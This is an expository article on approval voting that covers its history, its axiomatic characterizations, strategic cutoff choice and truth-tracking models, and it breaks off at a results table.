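# Approval voting as a rule for electing one winner: its guarantees and its failures

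## The rule, its ballots and three ways to judge a winner

Approval voting is a method of electing one person. Voters mark as many names as they like, each mark counts as one vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters do not rank the names they mark. The method differs from plurality voting, in which each voter marks a single name, only in the number of marks it allows. Scholars have studied it since the 1970s, largely because plurality voting works badly when there are more than two candidates. Two candidates with similar views can split a majority and let someone most voters oppose win.

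### Origins

Robert Weber named the rule in 1971, while he was a graduate student at Cornell. Two elections prompted him, as he recalls in *Approval Voting* (1995), and he had supported losing candidates in both. In the 1970 race for a US Senate seat in New York, a Democrat and a liberal Republican split the liberal vote, and the Conservative won with 39 percent. A year later, the Democratic nominee became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1 percent, while the Republican nominee won 28.9 percent and two independent Republicans together won 31.8 percent.

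The political scientist Steven Brams came to the idea through negative voting, under which each voter casts one vote either for or against a candidate. He was working on that rule in 1976 when he met Weber at a Cornell workshop that summer. As Brams tells it in *Mathematics and Democracy* (2007), they quickly saw that negative voting and approval voting are equivalent with three candidates, because a vote against one has the same effect as approving the other two. With four candidates the rules differ, since negative voting has no equivalent of approving two of the four. *Approval Voting* (1978), which Brams then wrote with the mathematician Peter Fishburn, compared approval voting with every other single-ballot method in which voters mark names without ranking them, and much of the later theory starts from its definitions.

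It is debatable who first described approval voting. Universal Workshop, the publisher of another work titled *Approval Voting*, dates the pamphlet to 1968, with first publication in 1977, and calls it the first specific description of the idea. Brams traces the practice itself to Venice and to papal elections from the thirteenth century on. In recent decades, scientific societies have used it to elect officers, and a few American cities have tried it in public elections.

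### Ballot, score and winner

Each voter *i* submits an approval ballot *Aᵢ*, the set of candidates that voter marks. A candidate's approval score is the number of ballots that include that candidate, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

This example is adapted from Brams and Sanver (2005), *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*. Seven voters face four candidates, W, X, Y and Z. Three voters approve only W, two approve X and Y, and two approve X, Y and Z. X and Y get 4 votes each, W gets 3 and Z gets 2. The seven ballots produce thirteen votes, so the percentages of voters approving each candidate add up to 186 rather than 100. Unlike in a plurality count, 57 percent of voters can approve X while the other candidates' percentages add up to more than 43.

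The count can end in a tie, which the rule does not resolve. Brams and Fishburn treat the outcome as the set of all candidates who share the top score. A draw with equal chances is a natural way to choose among them, as Endriss notes in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*. Ties are rare in large elections, but much of the theory depends on them because a single ballot can change the outcome only when it makes or breaks a tie.

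Marking nobody has the same effect as marking everybody, since neither changes the gap between any two candidates. With *m* candidates there are 2ᵐ possible sets of marks, and therefore 2ᵐ − 1 ballots that differ in effect. Plurality voting offers *m* + 1, one for each candidate plus abstention. With three candidates, approval voting has 7 such ballots and plurality has 4. With ten, they have 1,023 and 11.

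Plurality voting and approval voting nevertheless share a tally. Brams borrows a distinction between a balloting method, which fixes how people may vote, and a decision rule, which turns the votes into a winner. Approval voting changes the balloting method and keeps plurality's decision rule. Brams and Fishburn make the kinship exact by describing each rule of this family as the set of numbers of marks it permits. Plurality voting is {1}, a rule that requires exactly two marks is {2}, and approval voting is {1, 2, …, *m* − 1}, the largest set of all. (A full ballot of *m* marks drops out because it equals an abstention.)

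This closeness makes approval voting a useful baseline. When it elects someone other than the plurality winner, the extra marks account for the whole difference, whereas switching to ranked ballots changes both the ballot and the count. Approval voting is also easy to adopt. Weber points out that many voting machines already handle races for several seats by capping the number of marks, so officials need only raise the cap to the number of candidates.

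Lifting the limit on how many candidates a voter can mark strains the slogan "one person, one vote." Brams would replace it with "one candidate, one vote," because each voter votes yes or no on every candidate. His view is at least partly justified, since no ballot can change the margin between two candidates by more than one vote, however many marks it has.

Approval voting also has support among specialists. Laslier, in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (2011), reports a vote among participants in a workshop on voting procedures held in the summer of 2010. Approval voting won from a list of 18 rules, and plurality voting received no support. A poll of one workshop is evidence of experts' preferences rather than the rule's performance, but it helps explain why researchers so often compare other rules with approval voting.

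### Sincere ballots and the cutoff

Under plurality voting, an honest voter marks his or her favorite. Approval voting gives honest voters a choice of ballots. In the literature, a ballot is sincere if, for each candidate the voter approves, the voter also approves everyone he or she likes better. Brams and Sanver describe such a ballot as having no "holes." If a voter ranks W above X, X above Y and Y above Z, the ballot {W, X} is sincere, but {W, Y} is not, because it includes Y and leaves out X, whom the voter likes better.

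The same voter has three sincere ballots that can affect the result: {W}, {W, X} and {W, X, Y}. All three fit the ranking equally well and differ only in the cutoff, the point in the ranking above which the voter approves. The highest cutoff gives a bullet vote, which approves only the favorite, and the lowest gives a vote against the last-place candidate, which approves everyone else. A strict ranking of *m* candidates allows *m* − 1 sincere ballots that favor some candidates over others. With ten candidates, only 9 of the 1,022 ballots that do this are sincere, so sincerity is a strong restriction, but it still leaves the voter more than one choice.

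Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, say the rule's one major downside is that there is no "ground-truth" approval ballot, so anyone who wants to predict or evaluate a result must first make an assumption about cutoffs. The political scientist Richard Niemi, whom Endriss quotes, complained earlier that the existence of several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically." A voter who wants only to be honest still has to choose a cutoff, and a guess about who is likely to win is an obvious guide. Endriss accepts Niemi's point but adds that, because there are many sincere ballots, a voter willing to vote insincerely will often find a sincere ballot that serves as well as any insincere one.

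Brams and Fishburn, who defend the rule, concede in *Going from Theory to Practice* (2003) that approving a second choice can hurt the first, so each voter still has to decide how far down their ranking to approve candidates. Different cutoffs can elect different winners from the same rankings.

### Three yardsticks for a good winner

Judging a voting rule requires a standard for what makes a good winner, and voting theorists have not agreed on one. Three standards matter most for approval voting.

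**Total utility** is the sum of how much each voter values a candidate, so it reflects how strongly voters feel as well as whom they prefer. Weber defends a version of it by imagining a voter who must choose a voting rule before the candidates are known. Suppose just over half the electorate will slightly prefer one candidate and the rest will strongly prefer the other. Not knowing which group they will be in, the voter would want a rule that elects the second candidate, whose average value is higher.

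No rule for a single two-candidate election can bring this about if people vote in their own interest, as Weber admits, because a lukewarm majority still has the votes to win. He keeps the standard as a benchmark. His measure of a rule's "effectiveness," which he also applied in an earlier discussion paper, *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, is

(*U*(rule) − *U*(random)) / (*U*(best) − *U*(random)),

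where *U*(rule) is the expected utility of the candidate the rule elects, *U*(random) that of a candidate drawn by lot, and *U*(best) that of the candidate with the highest average. A rule that always finds the best candidate scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than a lottery scores zero.

Adding up utilities assumes that a point of value means the same for every voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* raises this as the problem of interpersonal comparison. Weber tries to avoid it by comparing a voter's feelings in one election with the same voter's feelings in others. Worked examples with stipulated utilities simply assume that the utilities are comparable between voters.

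A **Condorcet winner** is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote, and a Condorcet loser is one who would lose every such vote. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed this standard in 1785 in opposition to his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, who wanted to award points according to each candidate's place in the voters' rankings. Condorcet showed that Borda's method can elect someone other than the majority's candidate. Condorcet's standard uses only rankings, so it avoids the problem of comparing utilities.

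It has two weaknesses. First, a Condorcet winner may not exist. If one voter ranks A > B > C, a second B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Second, the two-way votes record which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much, so a majority with a faint preference outvotes a large minority with a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as the tyranny of the majority.

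**Acceptability** is the third standard, by which the best candidate is the one whom the most voters find acceptable. Brams and Sanver argue that voters' judgments of acceptability should take precedence over the standards of Condorcet and Borda, because rankings leave out important information. Two voters may both rank A > B > C although one can accept only A and the other would be content with either A or B. An approval ballot can record that difference.

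The argument is persuasive as a point about information, but acceptability is a nearly circular test of approval voting. If voters mark exactly the candidates they find acceptable, the winner meets the standard by definition. Acceptability tests the rule only when voters set their cutoffs for other reasons, such as protecting a favorite against a strong second choice.

The standards can disagree even with only two candidates. Suppose 51 voters value A at 10 and B at 9, 49 value B at 10 and A at 0, and everyone approves each candidate they value at 9 or more. A is the Condorcet winner, by 51 votes to 49. B has the higher total utility, 949 against 510, and is acceptable to all 100 voters, against 51 for A. Electing B rather than A lowers each majority voter's utility by one point and raises each minority voter's by ten. Approval voting elects B here, but only because the 51 voters approve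 both candidates and so in effect abstain. If they approved A alone, A would win.

Judging by acceptability can also give a different winner from the other two methods. Suppose 100 voters approve anyone they value at 5 or more. All of them value D at exactly 5, while 90 value E at 10 and the other 10 value E at 4. D is acceptable to everyone and E to only 90, but E has a total of 940 to D's 500 and would win a two-way vote by 90 to 10.

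### An electorate of 100 voters

In less contrived cases, the candidate with the highest total utility is often also the one the majority prefers. One example has 100 voters and three candidates, with each voter's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Voters | Ranking | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 14 | B > A > C | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | B > C > A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
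| 38 | C > B > A | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total utility** | | **456** | **688** | **412** |

A and C each have a large bloc of supporters who think the other worthless. B is the compromise between them, the first choice of only 22 voters but nobody's last. B's total is 40 × 6 + 14 × 10 + 8 × 10 + 38 × 6 = 688. The average of the three totals is about 519, so electing either A or C would serve these voters worse than picking the winner at random.

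The two-way votes also favor B, who beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 62 to 38. A beats C by 54 to 46. B is therefore the Condorcet winner and has the highest total utility, while C is the Condorcet loser and has the lowest. Supporters of A and C both value B at 6, but neither that value nor their rankings determine whether they find B acceptable enough to approve.

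## What the count guarantees when ballots are taken at face value

Those voters have to decide whether to mark a candidate they rate 6 because each of them sees three grades of candidate and the ballot records only two. Voters who see only two grades don't have this problem. For example, someone choosing a meeting date may be free on Tuesday and Thursday, busy on Monday, and indifferent between the two free days. Such preferences, called dichotomous, sort the candidates into a good group and a bad group, with indifference inside each. A ballot that marks the good group records these preferences fully, and most of the theorems in favor of approval voting concern voters who cast such ballots.

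### Majorities, utility and honesty

Take any two candidates, X and Y. A ballot can mark both, neither, only X or only Y. Ballots that treat the two alike do not affect the gap between them, so

score(X) − score(Y) = (ballots with X but not Y) − (ballots with Y but not X).

If voters have two-level preferences and each marks everyone in their good group, the voters who mark X but not Y are exactly those who prefer X to Y. The right-hand side is then X's margin over Y in a two-way majority vote. A candidate who alone has the highest approval score therefore beats every rival in such a vote and is the Condorcet winner. Candidates who share the top score tie with each other and beat everyone else.

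The same equation rules out majority cycles, because if A has a higher approval score than B, and B has a higher score than C, then A has a higher score than C. The economist Ken-ichi Inada observed in 1964 that majority voting produces a consistent ranking when preferences have two levels. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, point out that approval scores give this same ranking.

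Condorcet and Borda disagreed about how to choose a winner, but here their methods choose the same one. When voters can be indifferent between candidates, one way to compute a candidate's Borda score is to add up the candidate's margins against all rivals. With *m* candidates, X's sum is *m* × score(X) minus the total number of marks on all ballots. That total is the same for every candidate, so Borda's method ranks the candidates in the same order as approval voting. Dominik Peters noted in a 2021 lecture at Harvard that the winners agree under every natural way of extending Borda's method to preferences with ties.

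Plurality voting offers no such guarantee, even when voters' preferences are this simple. Suppose 60 of 100 voters like A and B equally and reject C, while the other 40 like only C. If the 60 split evenly, C wins a plurality vote with 40 votes to 30 each for A and B, even though C would lose a two-way race against either of them by 60 to 40. Under approval voting, A and B tie with 60 votes each.

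If we also assume that the gap in value between a good candidate and a bad one is the same for every voter, the approval winner maximizes total utility. For example, if each voter values a good candidate at 1 and a bad one at 0, a candidate's total utility equals their approval score. Two-level preferences don't ensure that the gaps are equal, so a lukewarm majority can still outvote a minority with far more at stake.

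A voter with two-level preferences also has no reason to mark anything other than exactly the good group. If the voter switches to that ballot from any other, and everyone else's ballots stay the same, the switch can add marks only to good candidates and remove them only from bad ones. The best score among good candidates therefore cannot fall, and the best score among bad candidates cannot rise. If a good candidate was going to win outright, one still does. If good and bad candidates were going to tie for first, either the good ones now win outright or the tie remains with at least as many good candidates and no more bad ones, so a fair draw is at least as likely as before to pick a good winner. If only bad candidates were going to win, the switch cannot make the outcome worse for the voter.

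For any other ballot, there is also some situation in which the honest ballot does strictly better. Suppose a voter leaves out a good candidate X, and the other ballots put X and a bad candidate Y in a tie, far ahead of the rest. Marking the good group elects X, whereas leaving X out keeps the tie or elects Y. A voter who marks a bad candidate does worse in a similar tie. Game theorists call marking the good group a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. A rule under which honesty is always a best choice is called strategyproof.

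This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As Endriss summarizes it, every non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more candidates sometimes gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. But the theorem concerns voters who may hold any ranking of the candidates, and two-level preferences are a much smaller class. Peters added in the lecture that the theorem applies again once voters have three levels of preference.

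Brams and Fishburn proved that, among rules that differ only in how many candidates a voter may mark, only approval voting is strategyproof for every voter with two-level preferences. Plurality voting is not strategyproof for these voters because someone who likes both A and B has to choose one, and the better choice depends on which of them has more support from others. Any cap or quota on marks creates the same difficulty for a voter when the rule doesn't let them mark exactly the candidates they like.

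### Conditions that only approval voting meets

These proofs show that approval voting has attractive properties, but not whether some other way of counting the same ballots has them too. To settle that, researchers prove characterizations, which are theorems showing that exactly one rule satisfies a small set of conditions, called axioms. Fishburn began this work for approval voting in 1978. In *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, Brandl and Peters (2022) collected eight characterizations and derived them all from one base theorem, which needs three axioms.

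*Consistency* requires that if two groups vote separately on the same candidates and some candidates win in both groups, those candidates and no others win when the groups pool their ballots. For example, if A and B tie for first in the north and B and C tie for first in the south, B alone must win overall.

*Faithfulness* concerns an electorate of one. If the only voter marks A and B, then A and B are the winners.

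*Disjoint equality* requires that when there are only two voters and their ballots have no name in common, all the candidates they mark tie for the win. If one voter marks A and the other marks B and C, all three win.

Approval voting meets these conditions because scores from different groups add up. It is harder to show that no other rule does. Peters presented a proof that adds imaginary voters, and a small example illustrates the idea. Suppose three voters submit {B}, {A, B} and {C}, so B leads with two votes, but a rule satisfying the axioms puts C among the winners.

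1. Give each voter a companion who marks whichever of B and C the voter left out. The companions submit {C}, {C} and {B}.
2. No voter shares a name with his or her companion. By disjoint equality, B and C are both among the winners in each of the three pairs. By consistency, both are among the winners when all six people vote together.
3. Now consider the companions alone. One {C} and the {B} produce a tie between B and C, and the other {C} breaks it, so C is their only winner.
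4. C also wins among the original voters, by assumption. Consistency then makes C the only winner among all six, which contradicts step 2. C therefore cannot have won.

In the general proof, a voter who marked both B and C gets no companion, and a voter who marked neither gets a companion with the ballot {B, C}. Whenever B has more votes than C, the companions include a surplus of {C} ballots, which leads to the contradiction. When the scores are equal, there is no surplus, and the same argument shows that if C wins, B must win too.

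Skeptics are most likely to reject the third axiom, disjoint equality. A rule that gives each voter one vote, divided equally among the candidates they mark, satisfies consistency and faithfulness but violates disjoint equality. If one voter marks A and another marks B and C, A gets a full vote while B and C get half a vote each, so A wins. Anyone who thinks that marking only one candidate expresses stronger support than marking several will prefer that result. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) characterizes the wider family of rules under which a mark counts for no more on ballots with more marks, including approval voting, which gives every mark the same weight.

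Other axioms also single out approval voting. *A Simple Characterization of Approval Voting* (Alós-Ferrer, 2006) uses faithfulness, consistency and *cancellation*, which requires all candidates to tie whenever they have the same score. For example, the ballots {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} must elect all three candidates. The result also showed that Fishburn had not needed to assume neutrality, the equal treatment of candidates. Cancellation allows a long ballot to be split into short ones. A ballot that marks everyone except A and B produces a tie among all candidates when combined with either the two ballots {A} and {B} or the single ballot {A, B}. Replacing {A, B} with {A} and {B} therefore doesn't change the winners. Once every ballot names only one candidate, only the candidates' totals can affect the result.

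Brandl and Peters also used conditions about changes to the list of candidates. The winners must stay the same when an exact copy of a losing candidate, approved by the same voters, is added, or when a loser is removed. Approval voting meets both conditions as long as voters' marks for the other candidates don't change. Voters whose preferences are finer than approve or disapprove might move their cutoffs for approval when the field changes, and the axioms do not cover that.

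Vorsatz (2007), in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, took a different route, starting from voters' preferences rather than their ballots and making strategyproofness one of the axioms. The other three are easy to illustrate:

- *Anonymity*: if two voters exchange preferences, the winners stay the same.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter exchanges the places of A and B, then A and B also exchange places in the result.
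- *Strict monotonicity*: if A and B tie and one voter who was indifferent between them comes to prefer A, then A wins alone.

With two-level preferences, approval voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, strategyproofness and strict monotonicity. Vorsatz shows that under a strategyproof rule, the choice between A and B depends only on how voters compare those two. If it depended on their opinion of C, some voter could gain by misstating that opinion. When as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. By strict monotonicity, one more supporter for A breaks the tie in A's favor, and further supporters of A cannot undo the result. The candidate with more approvals therefore wins any two-candidate contest. To extend this result to longer lists, the proof requires choices from shorter and longer lists to agree, so that a winner on the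 long list also wins against each rival separately.

Vorsatz reads the theorem as an extension of Kenneth May's similar 1952 characterization of majority rule between two candidates. The comparison fits because with two-level preferences, approval voting amounts to majority rule for any number of candidates. The theorem did not settle the case where the set of voters and the list of candidates are both fixed. *Approval voting and fixed electorate with dichotomous preferences* (Sato, 2019) settled it using a stronger form of strategyproofness.

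Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, no method of combining their rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of mild conditions. One of these is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of X and Y to depend only on how each voter compares X and Y. Maniquet and Mongin show that Arrow's conditions are compatible when voters have two-level preferences. Ranking candidates by approval score is then the only method that satisfies independence, treats voters alike, and follows the voters whenever they all prefer one candidate to another or are all indifferent between the two.

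If the collective ranking must also have two levels, with winners above and everyone else below, the order of two candidates can change even though no voter has changed how he or she compares them. Suppose one voter marks X and another marks Z. X and Z win, so X ranks above Y. If the first voter now marks Z as well, Z wins alone and X drops to the same level as Y. Ranking candidates by their full scores avoids this problem, since X stays ahead of Y by one vote to none. Maniquet and Mongin prove that no method limited to two levels can avoid it without making one voter a dictator.

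### Starting without approval ballots

All these theorems assume that voters either mark a candidate or do not, which makes it hard to compare approval voting with methods that use rankings or grades. Ceron and Gonzalez dropped this assumption in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*. In their framework, a ballot can be anything, such as a ranking or a set of grades, and a rule turns a collection of ballots into a set of winners.

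An endorsement rule translates every ballot into a list of endorsed candidates and elects whoever has the most endorsements. Approval voting is an endorsement rule, and so is plurality voting, which allows each voter one endorsement. Endorsement rules are exactly the rules that satisfy three axioms: consistency, the equal treatment of voters and candidates, and a condition called *no single voter overrides*. This last condition requires that when one more voter joins the electorate, at least one of the previous winners remains among the winners.

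Approval voting meets the condition because no ballot can change the gap between two candidates by more than one vote. A new voter can bring a trailing candidate level with the leader but not ahead. Borda's method fails because one ballot can change the gap by more than one point. Suppose 51 voters rank A > B > C and 50 rank B > A > C, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. A has 152 points and B has 151. A new voter who ranks B > C > A raises B to 153 and leaves A at 152, so B replaces A as sole winner. Score voting, in which voters grade candidates on a numerical scale, fails for the same reason. If A leads by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a new voter who gives B a 10 and A a 0 reverses the result.

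Two more axioms narrow the endorsement rules down to approval voting. The first is that every ballot must have an opposite, such that the two together leave all candidates tied. Plurality voting without abstention fails this axiom, since with three candidates no single-name ballot offsets a vote for A. The second is that a voter who can endorse a set of candidates must also be able to endorse any smaller set within it.

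Ceron and Gonzalez defend the condition about single voters as a democratic principle because they think one person should not overrule a majority's decision. The condition rules out every method that lets one ballot separate two candidates by more than another ballot can. In the Borda example, the newcomer prevails only because the other 101 voters were almost evenly divided. Someone who thinks strong preferences should count more than weak ones would accept that outcome and reject the condition.

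Their theorem also leaves open what counts as an endorsement, although its axioms imply that a rule should count endorsements. They note that one could collect grades from 0 to 10 and count every grade above 6 as an approval, and that the translation could even differ from voter to voter.

### What remains when voters see more than two levels

The main objection to this line of work rests on that gap. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, carries a review of Brandl and Peters's paper. The reviewer accepts the theorems but doubts that voters have two-level preferences. The reviewer draws on the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki to ask whether "approve" means "at least acceptable" or "at least good," and gives an example with five voters.

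| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If approval means at least acceptable, A wins by 5 to 4. If it means at least good, B wins by 3 to 2. In a two-way majority vote, B wins by 2 to 1, with two voters indifferent. The count correctly identifies the candidate who meets the voters' standard for approval in the eyes of the most voters, so the reviewer's conclusion that approval voting "gives arbitrary outcomes" is too strong as a verdict on the count. But the example shows that the Condorcet guarantee does not extend to voters with four grades in mind. Peters conceded to students in the lecture that without two-level preferences "we cannot give many guarantees" about the rule.

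Brandl and Peters's base theorem is about ballots, so it holds whatever voters had in mind when they marked them. The equation for the gap between two scores also holds, but it means only that the approval winner beats or ties each rival among the voters who marked exactly one of the two. Voters who marked both or neither drop out of the comparison, even if they have a clear preference. In the table, under the "at least acceptable" standard, the comparison leaves out voters 3 and 5, the only ones who prefer B.

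Approval voting only partly guarantees honest ballots. Brams and Fishburn showed that a voter with any number of preference levels should mark everyone in the top level and nobody in the bottom level, since every other ballot is weakly dominated. With three levels, every ballot that passes this test is sincere, and approval voting is the only rule in its family for which that is true. With four levels the guarantee fails, because a voter who ranks A > B > C > D may have reason to mark A and C but not B. No rule in the family is strategyproof for voters with three or more levels.

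Sincere ballots also give some protection against bad results. If every voter prefers B to C, every sincere ballot that marks C also marks B, so C can at best tie with B. When voters have strict rankings and a Condorcet winner exists, some set of sincere ballots elects that candidate. This second guarantee is weak, because other sincere ballots from the same voters may elect someone else.

### Ballots as evidence about the best option

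Approval ballots can also carry all the relevant information when voters disagree about a fact rather than about what they want. For example, several people may look at four photographs and try to pick the one with the most dots. One photograph is the right answer, and each ballot is a report that may be wrong about which one it is. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* traces this view of voting to Condorcet, who in 1785 imagined voters with a fixed chance of ranking any two options correctly.

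The standard way to combine such reports is maximum likelihood. For each option, one asks how probable the observed ballots would be if that option were the best, and then chooses the option that makes them most probable. In the simplest model for approval ballots, each voter marks the best option with probability *p* and every other option with a lower probability *q*, and all marks are independent. The ballots are then

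[*p*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *p*)]^(score(X) − score(Y))

times as probable if X is best as they are if Y is best. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, the expression in square brackets equals 3.5, so a lead of two votes makes the ballots about 12 times as probable. The option with the most marks is always the most likely to be the best one, and no other information on the ballots matters.

This model also gives a second justification for the consistency axiom. Probabilities of independent ballots multiply, so if B is the most likely answer given each of two groups' ballots, it is also the most likely answer given the combined ballots. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts a 2005 result by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that a rule that violates consistency cannot be the maximum likelihood rule for any model with independently drawn votes.

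In practice, a voter's approvals of different options are rarely independent. Someone asked to pick the best two of four can add one only by dropping another. Procaccia and Shah studied this case, which is common in crowdsourcing, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015). In the online game EteRNA, players approve up to eight designs for RNA molecules, and a laboratory synthesizes the most popular ones.

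The model assumes a true ranking of the options. Each voter's opinion is a distorted copy of that ranking, and the voter marks the top *k* options in it. The probability of a given opinion is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is its distance from the true ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every voter knows the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all opinions are equally probable. This distribution is called the Mallows model, after the statistician Colin Mallows.

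The answer turns out to depend on how one measures distance. The most familiar measure, Kendall tau, counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. With this measure, the options with the most marks are exactly the most likely best ones, for every set of ballots and every level of noise strictly between the extremes. The proof compares possible true rankings in twos. Take a ranking with Y first and exchange the places of X and Y. If *c* options lie between them, the number of disagreements with the ballots falls by

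(*c* + 1) × (score(X) − score(Y)),

where a disagreement is a case in which the ranking puts an option the voter left out above one the voter marked. If X has more marks than Y, every ranking with Y first therefore has a partner with X first that fits the ballots better.

The equivalence fails for four other standard measures of distance. Procaccia and Shah give an example with four options and five voters, who submit {B, C}, {B, C}, {A, D}, {A, B} and {A, C}. A, B and C each receive three marks, so they tie under approval voting. Under three of the measures, however, B and C are more likely than A to be the best option, whatever the amount of noise. These three are the largest number of places any option moves, the number of exchanges needed to turn one ranking into the other, and the number of positions at which the rankings differ. The likelihoods differ because A is marked with a different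 option each time, while B and C are marked together twice, and a count of each option's marks doesn't include this information.

To confirm that the lost information is the cause, Procaccia and Shah looked at cases where every voter marks only one option, or every voter marks all but one. The totals are then enough to recover all the ballots, though not who cast which. In these cases, approval voting finds the options most likely to be best under any model that treats option names alike, provided that the true best option is the most likely to come first in a voter's opinion (or, when voters mark all but one, the least likely to come last).

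The damage is usually small. In the five-voter example, the most likely best options are still among the approval winners, so the better rule only breaks a tie between those winners. Procaccia and Shah prove that this holds quite generally when noise is very low or very high. The exception is at low noise when distance is measured as the largest number of places any option moves. For that case, they construct seven ballots over five options for which no approval winner is a most likely best option.

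Procaccia and Shah also tested the two rules on data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had ranked either four images by their number of dots or four positions of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of about 20 rankings at each level. Procaccia and Shah turned every ranking into a ballot approving its top two options. They trained a maximum likelihood rule on 90 percent of the sets and compared it with approval voting on the rest. The trained rule found the right answer more often, but by at most 4.5 percent.

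That is a good result for plain counting, especially since the trained rule had learned from sets of ballots whose true ranking was known. The trained rule had to estimate a probability for each of the six possible two-name ballots, and with ten options and three marks it would have to estimate 120. The experiment is weaker evidence about elections, because its voters never decided how many names to mark.

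*Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) finds information in that choice, on the idea that people who know the answer mark fewer options than people who are guessing. For several noise models related to Mallows's, the maximum likelihood rule gives more weight to shorter ballots. In another model, the expected number of marks falls steadily as the voter's accuracy rises. A rule that gives shorter ballots more weight violates disjoint equality. If one person marks A and another marks B and C, it favors A. Disjoint equality, the axiom that singles out approval voting, therefore rules out a correction that would make the estimate more accurate.

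According to the same paper, a voter with no idea of the answer can still mark a single option, and the correction may fail if there are many confident non-experts and only a few hesitant experts. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) avoids relying on ballot length alone by estimating each voter's reliability when the same people answer several questions, each of which may have more than one right answer. The procedure starts with a guess about reliabilities, finds the most likely answers, revises the reliabilities to fit them, and repeats. The likelihood never falls between rounds. This is a sensible way to discount careless workers when labeling images, but in a public election it would violate anonymity by giving some citizens' ballots less weight than others'.

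## How a voter chooses where to stop approving, and how that decides the winner

A supporter of A in the electorate of 100 can vote honestly with or without marking B as well. To choose between these ballots, a voter who wants the best expected result has to consider how much they value each candidate and which close races are likely.

### Ballots that never make sense

A voter can approve their favorite and leave out their least-liked candidate without guesswork. Approving the favorite raises only that candidate's score, so the result either stays the same or moves in the favorite's direction. Leaving out the least-liked candidate is also safe because it can hurt only that candidate. For these reasons, any ballot that omits the favorite or includes the least-liked candidate is weakly dominated, as Brams and Fishburn proved.

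For a voter with a strict ranking of three candidates, only two ballots are undominated, one approving the favorite alone and the other approving the favorite and the second choice. With ten candidates, 256 ballots are undominated, and most of them are insincere, though all include the favorite. Under plurality voting, as Weber points out, any candidate except the voter's last choice can be the best one to vote for, depending on which close contests are most likely.

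### When another mark is worth making

A mark for candidate *c* changes the result only if *c* is in a close race for first place with some rival *j*. Let *p*(*c*, *j*) be the pivot probability, the chance that one extra vote decides between the two, and let *u*(*c*) be the voter's value for *c*. When the mark makes *c* win instead of *j*, the voter gains *u*(*c*) − *u*(*j*), which is a loss if the voter prefers *j*. The expected gain from marking *c* is therefore

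Σ *p*(*c*, *j*) × (*u*(*c*) − *u*(*j*)), summed over all rivals *j*,

and the voter should mark *c* if this sum is positive. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, credits the formula to Samuel Merrill's work in the early 1980s. It treats each mark separately, which is reasonable in a large electorate because close races among three candidates at once are much rarer than races between two. The pivot probabilities may all be tiny, but only their ratios affect whether the sum is positive.

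The formula agrees with the advice about favorites and last choices. For the favorite no term in the sum is negative, and for the last choice none is positive. For everyone in between, the answer depends on the voter's beliefs. A supporter of A, who values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, has an expected gain from marking B of

6 × *p*(B, C) − 4 × *p*(A, B).

This voter should mark B unless a close race between A and B is at least one and a half times as likely as one between B and C. If B were worth only 4, the voter should mark B only if a close race between B and C were more than one and a half times as likely as one between A and B. A close race between A and C does not matter to this choice, even if it is the most likely of the three, because a mark for B cannot affect it.

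A voter who knows nothing about the other voters might treat all close races as equally likely. With *m* candidates, the sum is then proportional to *m* × *u*(*c*) minus the total value of all the candidates, so it is positive exactly when *c* is worth more than the average candidate. The rule is then to approve every candidate above that average. Weber thinks the assumption suits the election of officers in a professional society, where members know little about each other's preferences. For three candidates, a large electorate and utilities drawn independently from a uniform distribution, Weber calculated that approval voting under this rule has an effectiveness of 87.5 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for Borda's method and 75 percent for plurality voting.

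The average rule always produces a sincere ballot, because it compares every candidate with the same number. The general formula can produce an insincere one. Suppose a voter ranks W > X > Y > Z and believes that any close race will be either between W and X or between Y and Z. Approving X could then only help X beat W, and approving Y could only help Y beat Z, so the best ballot is {W, Y}, which skips X. These beliefs are strange because they make X a contender against W but never against Y or Z.

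Weber shows that the gap disappears if the relative chances of two candidates being in a close race with a third are the same whoever the third is. This condition holds, for example, if each candidate has a strength and *p*(*c*, *j*) is proportional to the product of the two candidates' strengths. The voter should then approve every candidate they value more than the average of the whole field, weighted by strength. This average is again a single cutoff, and it moves toward the voter's value for whichever candidates seem strongest. Brams and Sanver regard the exceptions as rare enough to ignore and consider only sincere ballots.

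### One set of rankings, three winners

The 100 voters can elect any of the three candidates without anyone casting an insincere or dominated ballot.

| How the voters choose their marks | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cast bullet votes | 40 | 22 | 38 | A |
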